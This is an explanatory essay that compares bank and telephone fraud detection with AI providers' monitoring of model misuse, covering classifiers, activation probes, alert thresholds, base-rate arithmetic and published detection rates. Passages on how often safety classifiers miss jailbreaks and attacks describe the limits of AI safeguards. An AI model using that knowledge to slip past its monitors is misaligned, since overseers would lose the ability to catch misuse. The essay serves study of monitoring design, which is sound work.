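# What Fraud Detection Teaches About Monitoring AI Models for Misuse

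## How fraud detection and AI misuse monitoring work

Fraud detection is the search for dishonest transactions among a far larger number of honest ones. Banks, card issuers and telephone companies have used statistical software for it since the 1990s. Companies that run large AI models, such as Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (ChatGPT), now face a similar task. Their models answer written requests (prompts) from millions of people, a few of whom want help with a scam, a break-in or a propaganda campaign. Misuse here means that a person or group uses an AI model to cause harm or break the provider's usage policy. In usage-log monitoring, software and people examine stored prompts, replies and account data to find misuse.

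Fraud detection has decades of research behind it, although much of what practitioners know stays private. In *Statistical Fraud Detection*, Bolton and Hand (2002) reviewed the methods then used against card fraud, money laundering, telephone fraud and computer intrusion. They noted that firms release little data and describe their techniques sparingly, because publishing a technique helps criminals evade it. They also distinguished fraud prevention, such as PINs and passwords, from fraud detection, which begins once prevention has failed. A bank usually doesn't know when prevention has failed, so detection has to run continuously.

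### A card payment, from the terminal to the verdict

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues described a system modelled on the one their industrial partner ran every day. It has four automatic layers followed by a human one. The online textbook *Fraud Detection Handbook* presents the same scheme in "Credit card fraud detection system".

When someone types a card number into a shop's website, the payment page acts as the terminal, which is the first layer of fraud detection. It queries the card issuer's server, which checks within milliseconds whether the card is active, whether the balance covers the purchase and whether the buyer has made too many attempts. If the request passes, it is then checked against blocking rules, which are if-then statements that investigators write by hand. For example, a rule might deny any internet payment from an unsecured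 website. These rules use only the information in the request, and no person reviews the result before the payment fails, so they have to be fast and must very rarely stop an honest customer.

After a payment clears the blocking rules and goes through, the software continues to examine it. The raw record contains little more than the merchant, cardholder, amount, date and time, so the software adds facts about the cardholder's history, such as average spending, the usual number of purchases in a day and the locations of the last few. A purchase that looks ordinary on its own may be odd for this customer. Bolton and Hand gave the example of people who keep one card for petrol and another for the supermarket, so that a different sort of purchase on either card is a warning sign. Other patterns are suspicious on anyone's card, such as a sudden run of small electrical goods or jewellery, which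 thieves can resell easily.

Scoring rules and a statistical model then turn the enriched record into a score. Investigators also write the scoring rules. One rule might give a score of 0.95 to any payment that follows another from a different continent by less than an hour. Such rules catch only schemes that investigators already know, and different experts write different rules. The statistical model learns from past payments with known outcomes and estimates the probability that a new one is fraudulent. It can weigh many features together, but investigators cannot see how it reaches its estimate or correct it by hand. Bolton and Hand called the output of all such methods a suspicion score and stressed that statistical analysis alone can seldom establish fraud, so a high score is a reason to investigate.

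The threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert or acts. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues defined it by the investigators' workload. Let T be the payments that the issuer authorised on a given day, and let r(x) be the rank of payment x when the model sorts them from most to least suspicious. The day's alerts are then A = {x in T : r(x) ≤ k}, where k is the number of alerts that the investigators have time to check, and the threshold is the score of the k-th payment. They acknowledged that this is a simplification, since real systems raise alerts while payments are still coming in.

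The fifth layer is the investigators. They open the alert in a case-management tool, phone the cardholder, and record the payment as genuine or fraudulent. If it was fraud, they immediately block the card and check its other recent payments, so one alert can lead to verdicts on several payments. According to the textbook, some newer systems text the cardholder instead of involving an investigator when the score is among the highest.

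The system records each verdict as a label for the model to learn from. Investigators can label only a small fraction of payments. Cardholders supply more labels when they dispute a charge and the bank reverses it (a chargeback). Every payment that nobody disputes within a set period, perhaps a month, counts as genuine by default. The issuer typically retrains the model once a day, after the investigators have finished.

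Monitoring for money laundering, the disguising of where criminal money came from, works the same way up to the alert. After that, the account holder is the suspect, so calling them settles nothing. Since 1970, US banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000, which produced over 10 million reports in 1994 alone. They must also file a report, now called a suspicious activity report (SAR), on any transaction they find suspicious. Government investigators then take over. According to Bolton and Hand, it may take years to establish legally that a transfer was part of a laundering scheme, and some transfers never get a verdict. The bank seldom learns the outcome.

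### A prompt, from the classifier to the banned account

AI companies start preventing misuse by training their models to decline certain requests. A later safeguard at OpenAI is its intelligence team, whose job is "to catch the stuff that the other systems have not ...", according to Ben Nimmo, the team's principal investigator (OpenAI, 2026).

When a prompt reaches Claude, other programs called classifiers read it at the same time. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), these are versions of Claude, each with instructions or extra training to spot one type of violation, and several can run at once. A separate check compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. If a classifier detects an attempt to produce malware, for example, the system can steer the answer somewhere harmless by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing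 text that governs how the model replies. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply altogether. Like the bank's blocking rules, classifiers act before the customer has received anything. They also work under a similar constraint, since they have to process trillions of tokens (fragments of words) without using much computing power or disturbing innocent users.

Slower, more thorough checks come afterwards. A safety plan Anthropic published in 2025 includes more powerful classifiers that run offline and look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its safeguards. But some harm does not show in any single message. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the page or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with false clicks.

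*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a two-stage method for telling these apart. A model first condenses each exchange, however long, into a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted and what happened. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with a harm rating and references to the supporting exchanges. Staff use the rating to choose which reports to read. If a reviewer agrees that a report looks bad, they open the cited prompts and a random sample of the rest. The model was also told to flag plainly harmful conduct outside its list, which is how it caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

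Human raters at Anthropic compared the first-stage summaries with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to make a decision about harm. The team published no figure for how much misuse the whole method catches.

Scans of this sort need stored logs, but some business customers had contracts under which the provider stored nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026, ended that for the company's most capable models and required thirty days' storage. The stated reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when a classifier has flagged it, and a log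 they cannot alter records every access.

Regulated customers wanted their old no-storage terms back, and in September Anthropic offered a different arrangement. Under the plan in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), the logs sit in cloud storage that the customer controls, and eligible customers keep their no-storage terms on two of the newest models until the system is ready for them. The customer also receives the alerts, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concluded that regulated firms must now find staff to read them. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 24 November that the service had entered public beta. OpenAI had the same difficulty because its checks for customers without storage judged each interaction separately.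 Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that would look across interactions while keeping the no-storage promise.

Investigators come next, as they do at a bank, but an AI company's investigators do not rely on alerts alone. The team behind Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page also works from partners' tips and public sources. They establish what the user was doing and how, and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. At OpenAI, software does much of the searching and filtering. Nimmo recalled that a search for anything resembling a known propaganda network used to return "like 99% false positives". Now AI agents search by rough characteristics, and other agents discard the false positives. His colleague Albert Zhang described finding about five candidate cases waiting for him in the morning.

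The evidence in such a case is mostly behavioural. Zhang described a group of accounts whose users wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, were active during Beijing office hours, and had it write English posts about American data centres. The posts then appeared on social media under the names of apparent Americans. Nimmo said that before OpenAI acts, the investigator has to test the innocent explanation (a private citizen with an opinion), present the evidence to colleagues and get internal approval. Some cases fail at this stage.

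If an investigation confirms misuse, Anthropic may warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account, and it sometimes shares what it has learned with governments. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts that automated safeguards and investigators had found breaking its rules on cyber activity. It then used an analysis of those accounts to update its classifiers, much as a bank uses its fraud verdicts to update its scoring model.

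The companies publish selected cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on a model's output to copy its abilities). The people involved ranged from suspected state spies to criminals behind a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and cautioned that they are not typical. OpenAI's team has specialists in child safety, scams, terrorism, violence and covert influence. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian.

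### Measuring a monitor

The same few measures describe the performance of a bank's fraud monitor and an AI company's misuse monitor. Bolton and Hand give the example of a detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent records and 99% of legitimate ones, in a population where one record in 1,000 is fraudulent. The counts for 100,000 records are as follows.

| | Truly fraud | Truly genuine | Total |
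|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly fraud or misuse, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of those true cases that the monitor flags, here 99 out of 100, or 99%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly fraud or misuse, here 99 out of 1,098, or about 9%. Precision is low because there are so many innocent cases that even a 1% false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than there are true cases. If the bank lowers the threshold for flagging, the monitor flags more true cases and more innocent ones, so recall and the false-positive rate both rise.

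Bolton and Hand quoted an estimate that about 10 million of 12 billion card payments a year were fraudulent, or one in 1,200. Counts of banned accounts do not provide an equivalent rate for AI misuse. Anthropic's figure of 832 is the number of people caught, and a base rate would also require the total number of accounts and the number of misusers who were not caught.

### How the two problems differ

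At a bank, the cardholder will probably notice the one missed fraud in the table when they read their monthly statement.

| | Card fraud | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices the harm | The cardholder, who is the bank's own customer | Usually an outsider, who may not know that a model played any part |
| Cost of a missed case | Money, in an amount the bank can count | Anything from advertising spam to espionage or work on weapons |
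| Cost of a false alarm | A declined payment or a blocked card | Refused work, a lost account, or a stranger reading private text |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Largely, by refunding the money | Often not |
| What the monitor sees | A few fields and a spending history | The full text of prompts and replies, but rarely what the user did next |
| What the service can refuse | The payment, as a whole | All of a request or part of it |

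Stolen accounts are an exception to the first row. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group of extortionists who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner, like someone whose card has been stolen, could in principle notice the strange activity. The victims of the attacks, including a French retail chain, had no such connection to the provider. Sometimes the provider cannot tell whether there were victims at all. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes four operations in detail, and in three of them (a scheme to break into security cameras, a recruitment scam and a novice's malware) Anthropic could not confirm that the effort had succeeded.

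Card fraud losses are large in total but small as a share of spending. Bolton and Hand cited losses of 13 pence per £100 spent on cards in Britain around 2000, which merchants generally bore. They also counted the damage to customer relations when a bank implies that an innocent person may be a criminal. Some harm from AI misuse can't be reversed the way a bank refunds a payment. One espionage group in Anthropic's 2026 report copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

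An AI company's monitor has far more to read than a bank's, but the text may not show whether a request is misuse. Nimmo's example was a request for a post that supports one election candidate over another. It could come from an American who cannot find the right words or from an employee of a foreign police force who will publish the post from a fake account, and the model would receive nearly the same prompt from both. A fraudulent card payment is itself the offence and appears in the bank's records, but a prompt is usually a step towards something that happens elsewhere, so investigators have to look for it. In one Russian operation, they searched the social network X and found all six posts generated from a single request. One had 155,000 views and another had 57, because the accounts that published them had different numbers of followers.

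A card issuer must approve or decline a payment within milliseconds. A model provider makes what the offender is asking for, so it can train the model to decline, let it help with only the harmless part of a request, steer the reply, or withhold an ability from most customers. Sumers and colleagues observed that Claude regularly refused requests that would have broken the usage policy. Restrictions also affect honest users. When OpenAI restricted the most powerful cyber functions of its Astra model in September, it acknowledged that the limits would also keep some agencies and businesses from using those functions to repair their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

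## Rare misuse, false alarms and the choice of threshold

Most of the alerts in Bolton and Hand's example were false because only one payment in 1,000 was fraudulent. Serious misuse of an AI model is probably much rarer, so a detector with the same error rates would produce an even larger share of false alerts. Computer-security researchers worked through the same arithmetic long before anyone monitored chatbots.

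### Precision from Bayes' rule

Suppose a monitor examines N accounts and a share π of them are misusing the model. The monitor has recall R and false-positive rate F. Of the πN misusers it flags RπN, and of the (1 − π)N innocent accounts it flags F(1 − π)N. Dividing the flagged misusers by all the flagged accounts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of the evidence given a cause into the probability of the cause given the evidence. People who hear that a test is "99% accurate" tend to assume that its recall and its precision are both 99%, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. The rule is easier to use with odds:

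odds of misuse after an alert = π/(1 − π) × R/F

The ratio R/F is the number of times likelier a misuser is than an innocent user to set off the monitor.

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts active in a week, and 100 of them are misusing the model. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 90 of the misusers and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 innocent accounts. About 0.9% of these alerts are true, so an investigator would open about 112 alerts for every real case. The monitor is excellent by ordinary standards, since a misuser is 900 times as likely as an innocent user to trigger it, but nearly all its alerts are false because only 1 account in 100,000 is misusing the model.

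Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would rise only to 1.0% even if the monitor caught all 100 misusers. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, with recall unchanged, would raise precision to 8.3%. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a monitor that never flagged anyone would classify 99.999% of accounts correctly.

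Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this reasoning to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small office with a few dozen machines and users, whose systems wrote a million audit records (log entries of what users and programs did) each day. He assumed two break-ins a day, each touching ten records, and one security officer who also had other work. If ten records make one event, two events in 100,000 are hostile. A detector that caught every break-in and raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. At a more realistic recall of 70%, its precision would be 58%. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, precision would be about 2% even if the detector caught every break-in.

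Axelsson concluded that intrusion-detection software is limited more by its false-alarm rate than by its ability to recognise attacks. He then compared his requirement with published test results. Several detectors raised false alarms ten to a thousand times too often, so only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been true. The best detectors that look for patterns of known attacks came close to the requirement, but detection in that trial fell sharply for attacks the designers had not seen. Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was a guess. He also judged each event separately, although a real intruder may leave many traces.

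According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still raised false alarms on about one harmless case in a hundred, and only rare exceptions got down to one in a thousand. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every alarm costs too much when few users are hackers, while ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. It analyses policies of waiting before acting.

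### How rare the behaviour is

Card fraud is common by comparison. The standard public dataset, from researchers at the Université libre de Bruxelles, covers two days of European card payments in September 2013 and contains 492 frauds among 284,807 payments, or 0.17%. That rate is about twice the estimate of one in 1,200 that Bolton and Hand quoted, and about 170 times the base rate at the invented provider. If the provider's monitor screened those payments with the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would be 61% instead of 0.9%.

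There is no comparable count for AI misuse. The nearest figures from an AI company concern conversations with people in distress, which are not misuse but are similarly hard to find among ordinary ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of conversation.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
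| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In each row, the share of users is several times the share of messages, because a person who shows such signs in one message writes many others that show none. A base rate is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether it counts users or messages.

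OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially, because with events this rare, even small differences in how they are measured greatly affect the result. It compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and accepted some false positives to find a useful share of the relevant conversations.

The invented provider shows how bad the problem can be. Its monitor flags 0.1009% of accounts, so simply counting alerts would overstate misuse a hundredfold. The usual correction subtracts the expected false alarms. If f is the flagged share, then

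π = (f − F) / (R − F)

With the true false-positive rate of 0.1%, this gives back the 100 misusers. But if the provider had measured that rate as 0.09%, it would estimate about 1,200 misusers, and at 0.11% the estimate would be below zero. The estimate changes this much because an error of a hundredth of a percentage point is larger than the rate of misuse itself.

The uncertainty matters because precision depends heavily on the base rate. With 1,000 misusers among the 10 million accounts, the same monitor would have a precision of 8%. If misuse were as common as explicit signs of suicidal planning among ChatGPT's users, there would be 15,000 misusers and precision would be 57%. Petty scams and spam may well be that common, but attempts to build a biological weapon surely are not. A provider that uses the same software to look for both therefore faces two different problems.

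### A second check

Since one monitor can't be precise enough, a provider can pass its alerts through a second check before a person sees them. Suppose the hypothetical provider's second check keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 of the 90 misusers and 100 of the 10,000 innocent accounts, so investigators receive 181 alerts, about 45% of them true.

The improvement depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. Many of the 10,000 innocent accounts will belong to people whose work resembles misuse, such as security testers, crime novelists and toxicology students, and another program that reads the same text may flag them for the same reasons. If the second check keeps 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, 2,000 innocent accounts remain and precision drops to about 4%.

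| | Misusers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 | 0.9% |
| Second check, separate mistakes | 81 | 100 | 181 | 45% |
| Second check, shared mistakes | 81 | 2,000 | 2,081 | 4% |

The false-positive rate that matters for the second check is its rate on innocent accounts that the first check has already flagged. Testing the second check on random accounts would not measure this rate.

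Results from Google suggest that the pessimistic row is realistic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of spotting requests for help with cyberattacks, including asking a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a verdict. Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts, 14% of harmless security questions that experts had chosen because they resembled attacks, and 20% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had lower error rates of 0.2%, 7% and 13%, but its rate also rose more than thirtyfold on the difficult cases. A second check would see mostly difficult cases, because those are what a first check passes on.

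One remedy is to base the two checks on different evidence. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. An external classifier is a separate model that reads the text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared the two on jailbreak attempts by Anthropic's red-teamers, people hired to break the safeguards. The probe's ranking of the attempts agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's also let fewer attacks through than averaging two classifiers' scores. The experiment measured how much the checks overlap in the attacks they miss, but it did not directly measure whether they wrongly flag the same innocent people, which determines precision.

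Anthropic built its 2026 system on this combination. The probe examines every exchange and adds almost no computation, because it reuses what the model has already computed. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier reads the exchange, and the system refuses if a weighted average of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier) is high enough. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this escalation to passing a request up to a manager. Over a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system refused 0.05% of queries, so around 99 of every 100 escalated exchanges went through. Users never notice the escalation, so the probe can raise many false alarms without disrupting them.

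Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. They accepted the probe's classification when the score was very low or very high, and sent only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. Using the language model on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either tool alone, although the error bars were wide.

A second check can't recover cases that the first one missed. The invented provider's overall recall falls from 90% to 81%, so 19 of the 100 misusers now go undetected. This is a reason to set the first threshold low and leave most of the sorting to the second check.

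### Putting a price on mistakes

A threshold decides how many innocent people a provider will trouble to catch one more offender. The textbook answer weighs the costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a case is misuse, A the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging the case costs (1 − p)A on average, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − p. Letting it pass costs pM on average. Flagging is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)A, that is, when

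p > A / (A + M)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that wrongly stopping a card payment costs a bank $10 in phone calls and goodwill, and that missing a fraud costs $490. The threshold is 10/500, or 2%, so the bank should stop a payment even when it is almost 98% likely to be honest.

Suppose an investigator at the AI provider spends $20 of working time on each false alert, and a missed scam costs its victims $1,980. The provider should then review an account only if the probability that it is running a scam is above 1%. With the single check, that probability averages 0.9% across the 10,090 flagged accounts, so many of them must be below 1%, and the provider should raise its cutoff for alerts. The highest-scoring accounts may still be well worth reading, because the 1% threshold applies to each account's own probability. A harsher response calls for a higher threshold. If the provider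 closed accounts instead of reviewing them, and each wrongful closure did $2,000 of damage, it should close an account only if the probability is above about 50%.

The rule requires true probabilities, and classifiers often don't produce them. Developers commonly train classifiers on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, because otherwise there would be too few harmful ones to learn from. A score of 50% from such a classifier means only that the text is as typical of misuse as of innocent use. At the provider's base rate, the chance of misuse is still one in 100,000. Even a score of 99.9%, which multiplies the odds by 999, corresponds to a true probability of about 1%.

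Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds with a version of the cost rule. They minimised a weighted average of error rates, giving a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless prompts that look like attacks. They chose these weights because attacks are very rare and the monitor should almost never flag ordinary users, though it may occasionally flag a security question.

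Those weights imply how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but the ratio can't be worked out without the base rate. The average loss per prompt is π × (miss rate) × M + (1 − π) × (false-positive rate) × A, so weighting the false-positive rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate assumes that M/A = (1 − π)/(10π). If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a miss is as bad as about 100 false alarms. If one in 100,000 is, a miss is as bad as about 10,000.

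The cost rule works well for card fraud because a missed fraud has a known cost and a bank has thousands of them, so its losses stay close to the average. There is no agreed figure for the cost of helping someone with a biological weapon. If a miss costs $1 million and a false alert $20, the threshold is about 2 in 100,000, twice the provider's base rate. If a miss costs $10 billion, the threshold is 2 in a billion. The base rate alone puts every account on the service above that, and reviewing all of them at $20 each would cost $200 million a week. There is no record of past losses to help the provider choose between the two figures.

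No classifier can reliably distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, because developers would need millions of labelled cases near that level to check it. The cost of a miss, M, also depends on what happens afterwards. Most people who ask for dangerous instructions would never manage to use them, so M is a very large harm multiplied by a small and unknown chance that it happens.

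In practice, developers tend to fix the number of false alarms they can tolerate and accept whatever recall that allows. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues did this by setting the threshold according to how many alerts the bank's investigators could check in a day. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted each classifier they compared to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then checked which let through the fewest attacks. This method avoids stating how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more case of misuse, but the cap still implies a number, and a cap chosen to keep customers happy may leave more misuse undetected than is tolerable. Providers can also reduce the harm a false alarm does. Anthropic's system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it responds by refusing one reply. An honest chemist loses far less from a mistaken refusal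 than from a closed account, so the threshold can be lower.

### What current monitors achieve

The strongest recent results for cyber misuse come from a probe that Reflection AI built for its own model, Beam. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained the probe on about a million labelled chunks of agent sessions, in which a model carries out a long task using software tools. Each chunk was a single request, action or explanation. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a deliberately challenging validation set. On new sessions, it detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the text of each chunk, detected 72.7% with its threshold set the same way.

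The probe detected only slightly more harmful sessions than Kimi K3, 94.1% against 92.6%, and whole sessions are what matter for deciding whether to investigate someone. It also flagged more of the harmless chunks, 10.8% against 7.2%. Its advantage was clearer at a stricter setting, with at most 1% of harmless validation sessions flagged, where it detected 80.2% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 detected 64.9%. At that setting, the probe caught 92.1% of the harmful sessions the team had generated artificially, but only 72.7% of those from real deployments. A language model supplied the labels, so all these figures measure agreement with that model's labels.

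False alarms were much rarer on ordinary work. Among 3,217 harmless coding sessions by real users, the probe flagged 0.56% at the looser setting and 0.09%, or three sessions, at the stricter one. Its performance at the stricter setting is close to that of the invented provider's monitor, with slightly lower recall.

An October audit in *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026) covers more everyday harms. It tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages between people on platforms with young users. The software firm ImproveIT Solutions commissioned and paid for the work. The test used artificial messages in six categories, including payment fraud, romance scams and bullying, and most of the harmless messages imitated harmful ones. On English text, the service caught between 84.9% and 94.1% of harmful messages, depending on the category, and wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.3% of harmless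 ones. Across all the languages tested, it caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of those in which a third party described harm in progress.

The service raised no false alarms on English text in three of the six categories, but each category had only about 115 harmless messages. Tuzhykov calculated that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.2%, which would mean up to 320,000 false alarms in a population of 10 million. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in n trials rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3/n. Supporting a rate below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 harmless cases without a mistake. Supporting a rate of nine in a million, at which half of the invented provider's alerts would be true, would take more than 300,000.

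Anthropic has measured its classifiers on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that, with the first version, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. That is 19 conversations, which Anthropic said was not a statistically significant rise. Cunningham and colleagues obtained the 0.05% for the 2026 system from a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score live traffic without affecting it.

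Anthropic described the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.05% in the 2026 paper is the share of all queries refused, including harmful ones, so the false-positive rate is at most 0.05%. The 0.38% is a share of conversations, which usually contain several queries. For a like-for-like comparison, the 2026 paper reports that a rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries. By that measure refusals fell by about a third, while red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities about a quarter as often per attempt. Neither system's recall on real misusers is known, because red-teamers' failures show only how hard a system is to break.

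The table below applies the published rates to the invented provider's 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to misusers. In the Anthropic rows, every refusal counts as a mistake.

| Monitor and test | Recall | False-positive rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfano and colleagues, looser setting, challenging sessions | 94.1% | 5.44% | 544,000 | 0.02% |
| Alfano and colleagues, stricter setting, challenging sessions | 80.2% | 0.98% | 98,000 | 0.08% |
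| Alfano and colleagues, stricter setting, ordinary coding | 80.2%, from the challenging sessions | 0.09% | 9,000 | 0.9% |
| Tuzhykov, all English messages | 88.6% | 1.3% | 130,000 | 0.07% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Unknown | 0.38% | 38,000 | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Unknown | 0.05% | 5,000 | Unknown |

Even if the 2026 system caught all 100 misusers, its precision would be about 2%. That is tolerable when an alert only triggers an automatic refusal, but few providers would have enough staff to investigate every alert in the upper rows.

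The table also understates false alarms, because it applies each rate only once per account. The tests measured rates per session, message, conversation or query, and an active account produces many of these in a week. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.09% of sessions, and its mistakes fall at random, an innocent developer with 50 sessions a week has a 4.4% chance of at least one false alert that week.

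## Judging accounts instead of single messages

That 4.4% chance grows with use, and after 1,000 sessions the same innocent developer has a 59% chance of at least one false alert. *Mining personal banking data to detect fraud* (Hand, 2007) describes the same effect in card payments. A well-known consumer-credit organisation counted an account as flagged if the software had flagged any one of its payments, and Hand warns that this rule will eventually flag almost any account that makes enough payments. A monitor that judges accounts therefore has to weigh an account's events together instead of flagging the account because of a single event.

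### A customer's own history

Mobile phones in the 1990s broadcast two identification numbers without encryption. Thieves with the right equipment could "clone" a phone by copying its numbers into another one, and the network would bill their calls to the customer. In *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, Fawcett and Provost (1997) studied cloning at the telephone company NYNEX. They first tried to classify each call as legitimate or fraudulent, but their classifiers covered only about 60% of calls and got about 75% of those right.

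Fawcett and Provost gave two reasons why classifying calls one at a time failed. First, whether a call is suspicious depends on the customer's habits. A call from Brooklyn is ordinary for someone who lives there but strange for a subscriber in Boston. Second, even one customer's calls vary a great deal, so honest people occasionally make suspicious-looking calls. Any classifier that caught a useful number of cloned accounts also raised too many false alarms. Fawcett and Provost therefore compared a whole day of an account's calls with that customer's normal use.

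Their program, DC-1, first searched each cloned account for rules that separated the thief's calls from the customer's, such as "calls made at night from the Bronx". It found 3,630 rules that held in at least two accounts and kept 99 of them. It then turned each rule into monitors, which measured the customer's normal use for thirty days. If a customer averages five minutes of night calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two minutes, a day with 15 such minutes scores (15 − 5)/2 = 5, and a day with three minutes scores zero. Someone who lives in the Bronx and phones from there every night would need a far longer call to reach the same score. Finally, DC-1 learned how much weight to give the eleven most useful monitors and raised an alarm when the weighted total passed a threshold.

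Fawcett and Provost tested it on sets of 5,000 account-days, a fifth of them fraudulent. They assigned a cost of $5 to each false alarm and 40 cents to each minute of fraudulent calling that a detector missed.

| Detector | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 80% | $18,111 |
| Calls that overlap, or come from places too far apart | 82% | $17,578 |
| Classifier of single calls, with a customer profile added | 88% | $8,611 |
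| Sudden rise in total use | 88% | $6,938 |
| Thirteen hand-built methods combined | 90% | $6,557 |
| DC-1 | 92% | $5,403 |
| DC-1 and the hand-built methods | 92% | $5,078 |

Cost is a better measure of these detectors than accuracy, and DC-1 cut the loss by about 70%. Overlapping calls were a reliable sign of cloning, but on most fraudulent days the thief and the customer never called at conflicting times. Fraud was much more common in the test than in real life, so the table shows which detectors are better but not how many of their alarms would be correct in practice.

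Christopher Whitrow, a member of Hand's group at Imperial College London, did something similar with 175 million card payments that one bank recorded between August and November 2005. The payments came from 16.8 million accounts, 5,946 of which had fraud at shop terminals. According to Hand, Whitrow replaced the single payment with a summary of the account's activity over one, three or seven days, and tried seven kinds of classifier on both the single payments and the summaries. He trained them on a random 70% of the data in one test and on the payments up to the end of October in another, and used the remaining data for testing each time.

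Summaries of payments worked better than single payments in many of the tests that Whitrow and his colleagues published, but not in all. The length of time each summary covered made a large difference, and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, gained the most. Summaries also make one very odd payment count for less, because the software adds it to a week of normal ones.

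Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and colleagues (2016), in *Feature engineering strategies for credit card fraud detection*, kept the single payment and added the summaries beside it. For payment i, made at time t_i, they took the earlier payments on the same card within the last h hours:

S_i = {l : same card, 0 < t_i − t_l < h}

The model then received the number of payments in S_i and their total value, and the same two figures for payments that matched payment i in, for example, country and type. In the paper's worked example, a customer pays €250 and €400 in Luxembourg shops one evening, takes €250 from a cash machine, and pays €50 in a German shop just before one in the morning. The last payment looks trivial by itself, but the summaries show that the card has already spent €900 in a few hours and has made no other shop payment in Germany.

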